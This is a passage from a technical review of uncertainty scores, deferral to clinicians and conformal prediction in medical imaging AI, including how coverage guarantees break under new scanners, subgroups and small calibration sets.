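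The decision margin was the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and site, with a failure AUC between 0.65 and 0.69 for positive decisions, only a little better than guessing. Deferring the less certain half of one network's positive decisions in Hanoi would have lowered the share of false ones from 57% to 42%. Faulty labels could explain part of the weak result at the NIH, where software extracted the labels from written reports. But the margin did little better on the Stanford and Hanoi images, which panels of radiologists labelled.

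In the same study, Chapagai and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a prediction. Vendors and guidelines often present these maps as a safeguard, assuming that readers will notice when the model relied on the wrong region. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to a confidence-based error detector tuned on NIH data. This never raised the failure AUC by more than 0.011. For one network, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors on the NIH data but fewer on the Hanoi data, so adding the measure made the detector worse in Hanoi.

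Severe failures are easier to catch. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compared six uncertainty scores for a model that generates a contrast-enhanced image of the aorta from an ordinary CT scan. Four of the scores, including Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble, had a failure AUC above 0.9 when failure meant a Dice below 0.65 for the generated vessel in a slice. Detection became less accurate as the researchers raised this cutoff, because the scores were poor at distinguishing a good slice from a slightly better one.

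Monte Carlo dropout also performed well on scans from hospitals in five other cities, where its failure AUC was above 0.8 in most of the tests. The method ran the model 400 times per case, which took about 44 seconds. The result is encouraging, but the external set had only 61 patients, and the team had removed poor-quality scans and scans that its software couldn't outline properly. An unfiltered hospital workload would probably include more difficult images.

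A score can also still tend to rank wrong pixels as more uncertain than correct ones, yet be of little use because the model has failed almost everywhere. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes a test in which strong artificial noise and blur reduced the Dice coefficient from 0.76 to 0.19. The score's failure AUC for individual pixels fell only from 0.77 to 0.66, but most pixels were wrong, so deferring the most uncertain ones still left mostly wrong pixels. In that situation the score is more useful for rejecting whole images.

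Studies of deferral often report how much accuracy improves, which can obscure the errors that remain. In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, deferring the most uncertain 10% of images raised accuracy on the rest from 89.7% to 93.2%. At these rates, the model would get 103 of 1,000 images wrong, with 42 of those errors in the 100 deferred images and 61 in the other 900. Reviewing 100 images at random would catch about 10 errors, so using the uncertainty score catches about four times as many, but it still misses 59% of the model's errors. Deferring another 100 images catches about 22 more.

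An improvement in accuracy can also come mostly from healthy patients. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a test in which the resolution of digestive tract images changed. Accuracy was 68% on all images and 85% on the most confident quarter. Specificity in that quarter was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61%, so the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images there. If only the less confident images went to a human reader, nobody would review those misses.

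More accurate models don't necessarily give more reliable confidence scores. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, on brain MRI scans. These models can include a confidence score with each answer. The most accurate model, Gemma-4-12B, also had the highest stated confidence when it was wrong.

### Unusual images and wrong predictions

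Out-of-distribution detection and error detection are different tasks. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 images from its old scanner and 100 errors on 1,000 images from a new one. A perfect out-of-distribution detector flags all the new images and none of the old ones. It catches 100 of the 150 errors, but a radiologist has to read half of all the images, and the model was right on 900 of the 1,000 flagged. The detector doesn't indicate which of the new images to read first, and it misses every error on the old scanner.

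Zenk and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance was the best method on most of their datasets at telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines. Benchmarks such as *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), which compares out-of-distribution detectors on medical images, therefore can't show how many wrong predictions a detector would catch.

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested the distinction on fetal ultrasound. Their main model identifies which part of the fetus an image shows. They also trained networks to recognise the make of scanner, the type of image and the mother's weight group, and computed eight uncertainty scores from each network. The main model's accuracy fell at a second site, and fell further on images from less advanced scanners in Africa.

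Scores from the network that recognised scanners were best at detecting images from the other sites, which makes sense because that network had learned to respond to texture and noise. But when Wong and colleagues used the scores to decide which images the main model should defer, the main model's own scores generally worked better. A hospital may therefore need one score to detect changes in its images and another to choose which answers to check.

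Distance from the training data can also fail to detect something new. Ou and colleagues tested whether scores could pick out slices that showed a stent, a tube that holds a blood vessel open, since none of the training scans had one. Five of the six uncertainty scores had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85. A detector based on distance to the nearest training images had an AUC of 0.43 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. All the slices came from unfamiliar hospitals, so perhaps they were already so far from the training images that a stent added little to the distance. Only 18 patients had stents, so the figures could change with more cases.

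### Deferral and patient groups

An uncertainty score that works on average can do little for the patients the model serves worst. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays used to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors often treat pleural effusion with a chest tube, so a model can learn the same shortcut as in the pneumothorax example.

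Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the models deferred more cases. In the group with the lowest accuracy, however, accuracy fell on photographs of faces, and on the X-rays it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On a language task, deferring half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Accuracy in the worst groups was lower than it would have been if the models had deferred the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group.

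Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. This differs from the decision margin, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Deferral removes the cases with signed margins near zero and keeps the confident answers, both right and wrong. Suppose the signed margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the model defers every case between −1 and 1.

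| Average signed margin | Accuracy before deferral | Share answered | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

In the group that starts at 40% accuracy, more of the confident answers are wrong than right, so keeping only confident answers lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves of this general kind, 50% is the dividing line between accuracy falling and rising. Real curves needn't be symmetric, and in the endoscopy study, sensitivity (accuracy on abnormal images) started at 46% and still rose to 61% after deferral.

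Accuracy on answered cases also leaves out an important benefit of deferral: fewer of the model's wrong answers reach patients in every group. Deferral can't add wrong answers, and in the table they fall from 60 to 23 per 100 patients in the weakest group and from 16 to 2 in the strongest. However, the weakest group goes from about 4 times as many errors as the strongest to about 10 times as many. Whether patients are better off overall depends on how well and how soon someone reads the deferred cases.

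In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) found that deferring uncertain cases can also narrow an accuracy gap between patient groups. Their standard skin-lesion model was less accurate in one of two age groups, split at 60. As they removed uncertain predictions, accuracy rose in both groups and the gap shrank, because the model usually gave higher uncertainty scores to its extra errors in the weaker group.

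They then trained a model on equal numbers of images from each age group. The initial gap between the groups was smaller, but overall accuracy was lower in both, and the gap widened as they removed uncertain predictions. The same happened in a segmentation task when they balanced small and large brain tumours and measured the outline of the whole tumour. So a change that makes a model fairer before it defers uncertain cases can make it less fair afterwards, and developers have to test fairness at both stages.

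Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest error. It produced similar accuracy across groups before deferral, and deferral then improved accuracy for every group. Mehta and colleagues tried the same method on medical images with mixed results. The method requires a group label for every training image, so it can't target a hidden subgroup.

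Per-group accuracy isn't enough to judge deferral, because a model can achieve a low error rate in a group by answering very few of its cases. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of everyday photographs, therefore also reports how far the share of cases answered in the least-answered group falls below the overall share. If a model answers 80% of all cases but 30% of those in one group, the gap is 50 points. Patients in that group would get little benefit from the AI and might wait longer for a result. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that under-represented groups are especially at risk, because models tend to be more uncertain about them.

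*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares 133 disease classifiers and traces differences between groups to the use of one decision threshold for all patients. A single deferral threshold could have a similar effect if confidence scores are lower in one group. Chance alone also produces gaps between groups, so the study checks each gap against 1,000 resamples that show how large a gap to expect from chance.

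Few benchmarks can show how common these problems are in medical imaging. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks measure either differences between groups or the quality of deferral, but not both. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends splitting a score's shortfall into parts, such as unavoidable noise and poor ranking of errors, and reporting each part by patient group.

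## Conformal prediction and the conditions of its guarantee

The scores in those benchmarks rank cases by how doubtful they are, but a hospital can't read an expected error rate from the ranking. Conformal prediction provides such a rate. For each image, it outputs a set of possible labels, such as "mole or melanoma", and the set contains the true label at a rate the user chooses beforehand, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method in the 1990s, and it works with any trained model. Its guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which a new scanner usually breaks.

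### The algorithm

Most people use the split version of conformal prediction, which divides the labelled cases between training and calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the following steps for a classifier.

1. Choose a tolerated error α, such as 10%, and set aside n labelled calibration cases that the model did not train on.
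2. Give each calibration case a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true label. It is near 0 when the model was confidently right and near 1 when it was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, compute 1 minus the probability for every possible label. The set contains each label for which this number is at most q.

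With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A skin photograph with probabilities of 0.75 for a mole, 0.15 for melanoma and 0.10 for a wart gets the set "mole". One with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 for the same labels gets "mole or melanoma".

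### Why the set contains the true label 90% of the time

The guarantee follows from ranking the new image's score, computed with its true label, among the 99 calibration scores. Nobody knows this score in practice, but it only has to exist for the argument to hold. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest calibration score, and the true label is in the set. Ties can only raise the coverage.

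The n + 1 in step 3 counts the new case. With 100 calibration cases, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the formula uses the 91st. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) prove the general version in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not assume that the model is accurate, so a bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets. If the scores were pure noise and there were ten possible diagnoses, the average set at 90% coverage would contain about nine of them. Coverage alone is therefore a poor reason to trust a model, and a comparison of two conformal systems should also include the size of their sets.

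### Sets with one label

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to cases selected by the size of their prediction sets, as when the model answers if the set has one label and a radiologist reads the rest. They found several publications that select cases this way.

For example, with two labels, cancer and no cancer, and 90% coverage, about 100 of 1,000 sets lack the true label. A set with both labels always includes the true label, so all 100 errors are in single-label sets. If 500 images get both labels, the model is wrong on 100 of the other 500, or 20% of the cases it answers. If 800 get both, it is wrong on 100 of the other 200, or half. For deferral, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different calibration procedure. It chooses a confidence threshold so that accuracy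 on the answered cases reaches a target with high probability, but it also requires calibration cases that match the new ones.

### Coverage within patient groups

Coverage of 90% is an average over all patients. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If the prediction sets cover 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients, overall coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 62% = 90.5%, and the guarantee holds. It would hold even if a group making up 10% of patients had no coverage and everyone else had 100%.

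The standard remedy is group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, which sets each group's threshold using only that group's calibration cases. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) shows that the ranking argument then applies within each group, so coverage is at least 90% in every group.

Groups can also be diagnoses. The true diagnosis of a new image is unknown, so the algorithm checks each candidate label against its own threshold. If the threshold for "cancer" comes from cancer cases alone, at least 90% of cancers will have "cancer" in their sets. This is close to a guarantee on sensitivity, which overall coverage doesn't provide.

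A group needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases to have a finite threshold. With fewer, k is larger than n, so there is no k-th smallest score. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) defines the threshold as infinite in this case, which puts every label in every set.

| Tolerated error | Fewest calibration cases per group | Patients needed if the group is a disease affecting 1 in 2,000 |
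|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 38,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 198,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 2 million |

A tolerated error of 0.1% for each of the 8,000 combinations of scanner, protocol, finding and patient group in the earlier example would take at least about 8 million calibration cases. With only the minimum number of cases in a group, the threshold is the group's highest score, so a single mislabelled case can set it. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) describes a materials study in which 87 calibration cases had to serve four groups at a tolerated error of 10%. Over 50 random splits, the threshold was the group's highest score 26% of the time.

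Mehrtens and colleagues add that if a hospital did have that many extra labelled cases, it might do better to train the model on them. Group-wise calibration also requires knowing each new patient's group, or at least having a threshold for each possible diagnosis, so nobody can set a separate threshold for a hidden subgroup.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

A patient would like a 90% guarantee for people exactly like them, but researchers proved in the 2010s that no useful method can provide this without further assumptions. For predictions of a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, Barber and colleagues state that any method with this guarantee must give intervals of infinite average length for almost every patient, unless exact duplicates of that patient's data can occur.

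This is because practically no two patients have identical data. No number of calibration cases can rule out that the right answer changes abruptly at one exact image. A method that assumes nothing must allow for that possibility, and therefore for every answer. Assuming that similar images have similar diagnoses avoids this problem, but the guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds.

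Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Only 0.5% of patients are then missed, and even if they all belong to one such subgroup, they are at most 5% of it. This higher coverage makes the predictions very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

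To guarantee 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of patients, including subgroups nobody has identified, a hospital would need overall coverage of about 99.9%. That requires at least 999 calibration cases, and most of the prediction sets would probably be too large to be useful. With enough data, a hospital can still guarantee coverage for a limited list of subgroups named in advance.

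### Small calibration sets

The ranking argument also averages over calibration sets. It treats the 99 calibration cases and the new case as one fresh random draw, but a hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the guarantee is therefore misleading for small calibration sets, even though it formally holds for sets of any size.

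With 10 calibration cases and a tolerated error of 10%, the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores. Coverage is below 85% if all 10 fall in the lowest 85% of the population's scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Kladny and colleagues found almost the same figure, 19%, when they repeatedly calibrated a classifier of bowel tissue on 10 images. This probability falls to about 6% with 99 cases and 1.5% with 200, the size at which the shortfall disappeared in their experiment. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

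Setting a separate threshold for each group repeats this problem in every group. Nine cases are enough for a 90% guarantee on average, but a hospital needs a few hundred per group to be confident that its own threshold works. That is more than the 138 positive cases needed to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. So for any one group, conformal prediction doesn't require fewer labelled cases than ordinary validation.

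Full conformal prediction, the original version, uses labelled cases more efficiently because it doesn't split them. It adds the new image to the data with each candidate label and refits the classifier each time, which is far too slow for a large network. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) reduces the work by discarding unlikely labels, then refitting only a simple classifier on top of a frozen network. This took about 30 milliseconds per image on a benchmark with 1,000 labels, and coverage varied less than with the split version.

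### Conformal risk control

A set of labels doesn't suit a tumour outline, which can be partly right. Conformal risk control replaces "is the true label in the set?" with a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is, and keeps the average loss below a chosen level. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use the share of tumour pixels that an outline misses. A setting λ controls how generous the outline is, because it includes every pixel with a tumour probability of at least 1 − λ. The algorithm picks the smallest λ for which

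(n × average loss on the calibration images + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

B is the largest possible loss, here 1 for missing the whole tumour. The formula assigns this loss to the new image, so by the same shuffling argument the expected loss is at most α. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss on those images must be at most 9.91%. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set lacks the true label and 0 otherwise.

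Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on photographs of polyps, growths in the bowel, with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the outlines missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average. But an average of 10% could mean that every outline misses a tenth of its polyp, or that one outline in ten misses the whole polyp and the rest are complete. The guarantee allows both, although the second is much worse for patients. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much healthy tissue the outlines include.

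The loss must never rise as the outline becomes more generous. The share of missed pixels meets this condition, but 1 minus the Dice coefficient doesn't, because it rises once the outline grows past the tumour's edge. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail badly when the condition isn't met. They replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more generous one. This is useless for Dice, since the most generous outline covers the whole image and scores close to zero. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead gives guarantees for algorithms whose chosen setting barely changes when one case is added or removed.

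### What a new scanner does to the guarantee

On a new scanner, a new case's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose 10% of true labels scored above the threshold of 0.8 on the old scanner. If the new scanner's processing makes tumours fainter, the model gives them lower probabilities, and perhaps 25% of true labels now score above 0.8. Coverage then falls from 90% to 75%. The prediction sets won't necessarily get larger, because the model may be confident in the wrong labels, so their size may not reveal the drop.

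A change in prevalence can also lower coverage, even if the equipment stays the same. If the prediction sets cover 95% of healthy patients and 75% of ill ones, overall coverage is 90% where a quarter of patients are ill and 85% where half are. Using a separate threshold for each diagnosis prevents this, as long as the mix of images within each diagnosis doesn't change.

Angelopoulos and Bates bound how far coverage can fall under other shifts. With an ordinary threshold, it falls by at most about twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If the target is 90%, a distance of 5 points leaves coverage of at least about 80%. But for many scanner changes, the bound guarantees nothing. If software can tell old images from new ones 99% of the time, the distance is at least 98 points. Actual coverage may still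 be fine in such cases.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee when the mix of images changes but the relation between image and diagnosis doesn't, a situation called covariate shift. Each calibration case gets a weight,

w(x) = how common images like x are now / how common they were in calibration.

The threshold is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the cases. The total includes the new image's weight, which is placed at an infinite score because the image's true score is unknown.

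Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of an MRI model calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, and then used where 5% of patients are infants. Infants get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and adults 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Uneven weights make some cases count for little, and a common formula for the effective number of cases is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For 500 infants and 500 adults this gives about 552, a modest loss. In an experiment on aircraft wing noise, Tibshirani and colleagues created a shift that reduced coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%. Because they had designed the shift, they knew the true weights, and weighting brought coverage back to 90.8%, although it varied more from trial to trial.

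For images, the weights can be estimated by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an image a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). The better the classifier separates old images from new ones, the less useful the weights become. Suppose it is 99% accurate and gives every image a probability of either 0.01 or 0.99. Of 1,000 calibration images, about 990 are classified as old and get a weight of about 0.01, while about 10 are classified as new and get a weight of 99. The effective number of cases is about 10, so the threshold depends almost entirely on those 10 images.

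If a classifier distinguishes old-scanner images from new-scanner images with 99.9% accuracy, it mistakes about one calibration image for a new one, and a typical image from the new scanner gets half of the total weight. That half is assigned an infinite score, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. These numbers are realistic, since Sharma and Tapadiva's classifier identified the source of blood-cell images with at least 99% accuracy. If old and new images don't overlap at all, the weights are undefined.

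Even with overlap, weighting can't help when the relation between image and diagnosis changes, as in the earlier example of processing that makes dense tissue look like a tumour. Weighting is much better suited to an ageing population than to a change of scanner.

### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

Separate thresholds and weights both assume that something stays fixed. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied joint shift, in which the images and their relation to the diagnosis may both change in any way. They proved that labelled old cases and unlimited unlabelled new ones are not enough to find useful thresholds for each diagnosis.

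Suppose some images from a new scanner have a bright haze. In one scenario, none of the hazy images shows cancer. In another, some do, and the model gives those cancers a low probability. The old labelled images and the new unlabelled images are the same in both scenarios. A method that guarantees 90% coverage of cancers in both therefore has to add "cancer" to the prediction sets of many hazy images, and all of those additions are unnecessary in the first scenario. Collecting more unlabelled images gives a more precise estimate of how common the haze is, but does not show whether any of the hazy images show cancer.

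The result still allows coverage alone, since a set with every label always contains the true one. It also allows methods that assume covariate shift or a pure change in prevalence, but an unlabelled sample can't confirm either assumption.

Han and colleagues also tested thresholds from old data on everyday images and videos. For a model calibrated on clip art and used on photographs, average coverage was 98%, but coverage of the worst class was 19%. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised worst-class coverage to 86%. For another model, calibrated on sketches and used on photographs, separate thresholds raised worst-class coverage only from 46% to 62%, and the average prediction set grew from 5 labels to 14. A user could not have predicted from the old data's thresholds which of these results to expect.

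The remaining repair is to label some new cases and recalibrate. Han and colleagues calculate how many are needed to be 95% confident that the thresholds for all classes give at least 90% coverage. For a model with two answers, cancer and no cancer, their formula gives a minimum of 42 labelled cases of each kind from the new scanner. At 7 cancers per 1,000 women, a screening unit would need about 6,000 examinations to find 42 cancers. The prediction sets would also be large at first. In a test with 60 classes, where the minimum was 74 cases per class, sets calibrated on 79 cases per class were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-wise calibration on the same cases. With 149 cases per class, they were still 2.25 times as large.

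## Tests of conformal prediction on new scanners, rare tissue and subgroups

A new scanner can break the conformal guarantee without making the prediction sets any larger, so the method has to be tested experimentally. In an early study, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) added conformal prediction to an AI system that detects and grades prostate cancer in biopsies, and tested it on new scanners, new laboratories and rare tissue.

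### Prostate biopsies under familiar conditions

Olsson and colleagues trained the system on 6,951 biopsies from a Swedish screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 and used another 837 for calibration. They set one threshold for benign tissue and one for cancer, each with a tolerated error of 0.1%. If the prediction set contains both labels, a pathologist reads the biopsy.

The researchers tested the system on 794 biopsies from other men in the same trial, prepared in the same laboratory and scanned on the same machines. They also tested it on 179 biopsies of tissue that was rare or absent in its training data.

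| Test | Errors of the AI alone | Errors with conformal prediction | Deferred to a pathologist | Correct single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions (794) | 14 | 1 | 175 (22%) | 618 |
| Rare tissue (179) | 44 | 3 | 143 (80%) | 33 |

Under familiar conditions, the AI alone missed 10 cancers and called 4 benign biopsies cancer. With conformal prediction, it made one error, a missed cancer. The 175 deferred biopsies contained about 13 of the 14 errors, while 175 biopsies picked at random would have contained about 3. Olsson and colleagues also estimated that the AUC would rise from 99.7% to 99.9% if the AI and a pathologist worked together. But they assumed, without testing it, that the pathologist would read the deferred biopsies as accurately as an expert.

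Grading was harder, and the AI alone gave the wrong grade, out of five, to 117 of 354 cancers. With a coverage target of 80%, the prediction sets contained the right grade for 285 cancers (81%), so the guarantee held. However, only 132 of those sets contained a single grade.

Sets with several grades may still be reasonable, because pathologists often disagree about the grade. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, the 80% sets contained 83% of the specialists' individual votes. Sets with more than one grade typically had two.

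### A 99.9% level from 837 calibration cases

A tolerated error of 0.1% normally requires at least 999 calibration cases for each label. Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers for calibration. With so few, the standard algorithm puts both labels in every prediction set, so a pathologist would have had to read all 794 test biopsies.

Their methods section describes a slightly different rule. For each label, the software computes a p-value, the proportion of calibration cases with that label that have a more extreme score than the new biopsy. It drops the label if the p-value is 0.001 or less. With 471 benign calibration cases, the smallest p-value above zero is 1/471, or about 0.002, so the software drops "benign" only when none of the 471 has a more extreme score than the new biopsy.

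The ranking argument gives this a probability of 1/472 (0.21%) for a truly benign biopsy and 1/367 (0.27%) for a cancer. If the software followed this rule, the calibration data supported coverage of about 99.8% for benign tissue and 99.7% for cancer, and a target of 99.99% would have produced the same sets.

The test was too small to reveal the difference. The expected number of errors in 794 biopsies is 0.8 at a true error rate of 0.1% and 1.9 at the rates above, so a single error fits either. It also fits a true error rate of up to 0.7%. The 837 calibration biopsies came from only 123 men, and biopsies from the same man tend to be similar, so they contain less information than 837 independent cases would.

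### Rare tissue

Of the 179 unusual biopsies, 108 showed benign conditions that can look like cancer and 71 showed rare forms of cancer. On its own, the AI called 34 of the benign biopsies cancer and missed 10 of the cancers.

With conformal prediction, all 33 correct single answers were for cancers. The system gave a single answer for only two of the 108 benign biopsies, and both answers were wrong. These biopsies showed Cowper's glands, which are normal glands near the prostate. The third error was a missed cancer of a type that resembles atrophy (shrunken tissue).

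Three errors in 179 biopsies is 1.7%, or 17 times the tolerated rate, so the guarantee did not hold for rare tissue. Among the 36 biopsies that the system answered, the error rate was 8%. Yet far fewer wrong answers would have reached patients than with the AI alone, because the system deferred 80% of the rare-tissue biopsies, compared with 22% of the ordinary ones.

The deferrals were much less useful for identifying which rare biopsies the AI had misread. The system deferred 143 of the 179 and caught about 41 of the 44 errors, while deferring 143 at random would have caught about 35. Nearly all the benefit came from recognising that the tissue was unusual. That is still valuable, and it adds little work if such tissue is rare. If 1% of a laboratory's biopsies are of these types, deferring 80% of them adds 8 biopsies per 1,000 to the pathologists' work.

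### The guarantee on new scanners and at new hospitals

To isolate the effect of the scanner, Olsson and colleagues trained a version of the system on Aperio images only and tested it on 449 slides that they had scanned on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu machine. The guarantee held on the Aperio scans but failed on the Hamamatsu scans, where the error rate was above the tolerated rate at every setting. The tissue and diagnoses were the same in both sets of scans, so the scanner must have caused the failure.

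The main system's guarantee also failed on 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, where both the laboratory and the scanner were new to the system. Olsson and colleagues plot these results across all tolerated error rates. The curves show the failure clearly, but not how many cancers the 99.9% setting would have missed.

Later studies found the same failure in other kinds of images. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumour in small patches of lymph-node slides from three hospitals. Coverage fell below the target on patches from two other hospitals, and also when they kept the original hospitals and changed only the proportions of tumour and healthy patches.

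*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) measures the failure for a model that outlines blood vessels in retinal photographs. The photographs come from three public databases, each with a different camera and population. Conformal risk control on one database was supposed to limit the share of missed vessel pixels to 15% on average. On a more difficult database, the outlines missed 27%, and nothing in the output revealed the excess.

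Rescaling the model's probabilities can't repair this if it keeps the pixels in the same order, because the calibrated threshold moves with the probabilities and the outline stays the same. Weighting the calibration images also failed, because a classifier could distinguish the sites almost perfectly (AUC 1.00).

### Recalibrating with local cases

Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage at new hospitals using 1,000 labelled patches from those hospitals. Their dataset has only 50 slides from five hospitals, so the patches came from a small number of slides. The result doesn't establish how many patients a hospital would need to restore coverage.

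In the retinal study, six labelled images were enough to restore the limit at both new sites. Six is also the smallest number for which the standard formula for conformal risk control can give a 15% limit at all. With six images and a largest possible loss of 1, the formula requires

(6 × average loss + 1) / 7 ≤ 0.15,

so the outlines may miss at most 0.8% of the vessel pixels in those six images. That takes a very generous outline, which will probably include a lot of background. With 20 images, the outlines could miss up to 10.8%. Six images may therefore be enough for a valid limit but too few for a good outline.

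Some studies that report success at a second site recalibrated there first. One is *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced TRUECAM, a set of additions to a pathology model. TRUECAM estimates uncertainty from how far an image is from the training data, discards ambiguous parts of the slide, and applies conformal prediction to the rest. It was tested mainly on telling two types of lung cancer apart.

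At a target of 95%, TRUECAM deferred about 15 of 89 patients from the archive that supplied the training data and reduced the errors of an older type of network from 14 to fewer than 4. For the external test, Zhang and colleagues used a different collection of slides from 416 patients, calibrating on 100 patients and testing on the other 316. Coverage met the target at all three levels they tried. This supports local recalibration, but it isn't evidence that a guarantee carries over from one site to another.

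Strict targets also left fewer patients with a useful answer. At a 99% target, the threshold was the highest of the 100 calibration scores. The published comparisons imply that a version of TRUECAM without the slide filter gave a correct single answer for only about a fifth of the 316 patients. Most of the others would have gone to a pathologist.

The journal version of the TRUECAM study appeared in June 2026. According to an announcement from Vanderbilt Health, where some of the researchers work, this version adds slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and from cancers of other organs, and the error rates reliably met their targets. The announcement gives no figures.

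Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, recalibrated a breast screening model in a similar way but without conformal prediction. They trained the model on American and Australian mammograms to pick out examinations that no radiologist would need to read, then applied it to a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. They chose the threshold on 1,200 local examinations, 30 of them with cancer, and tested it on 4,797 others, 119 with cancer. They used the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate an upper limit, at 99% confidence, on the cancer rate among the dismissed examinations.

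| Sensitivity target | Examinations dismissed | Upper limit on cancer rate among them | Cancers dismissed (implied by the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 1.06% | 1 |
| 95% | 20% | 1.37% | 5 |

A model trained in the ordinary way missed the 98% target in the same test. But 30 cancers are too few to reliably set a threshold for 98% sensitivity. Missing one of the 30 lowers sensitivity to 96.7%, so the threshold had to be no higher than the lowest score among them. By the ranking argument, the next cancer has a 1/31 chance of scoring lower than all 30. Thresholds chosen this way therefore give an average sensitivity of about 96.8%, so reaching 98% in the test took some luck.

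The upper limits also depend on the number of cancers in the dataset. In the test set, 2.5% of examinations showed cancer, so a limit of 1.06% means the dismissed group was much safer than average. In a screening unit with 7 cancers per 1,000 women, examinations dismissed at random would have a cancer rate of 0.7%, already below that limit. A hospital needs to compare the limit with its own cancer rate before it concludes that the model is selecting safe examinations.

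### Coverage by disease and patient group

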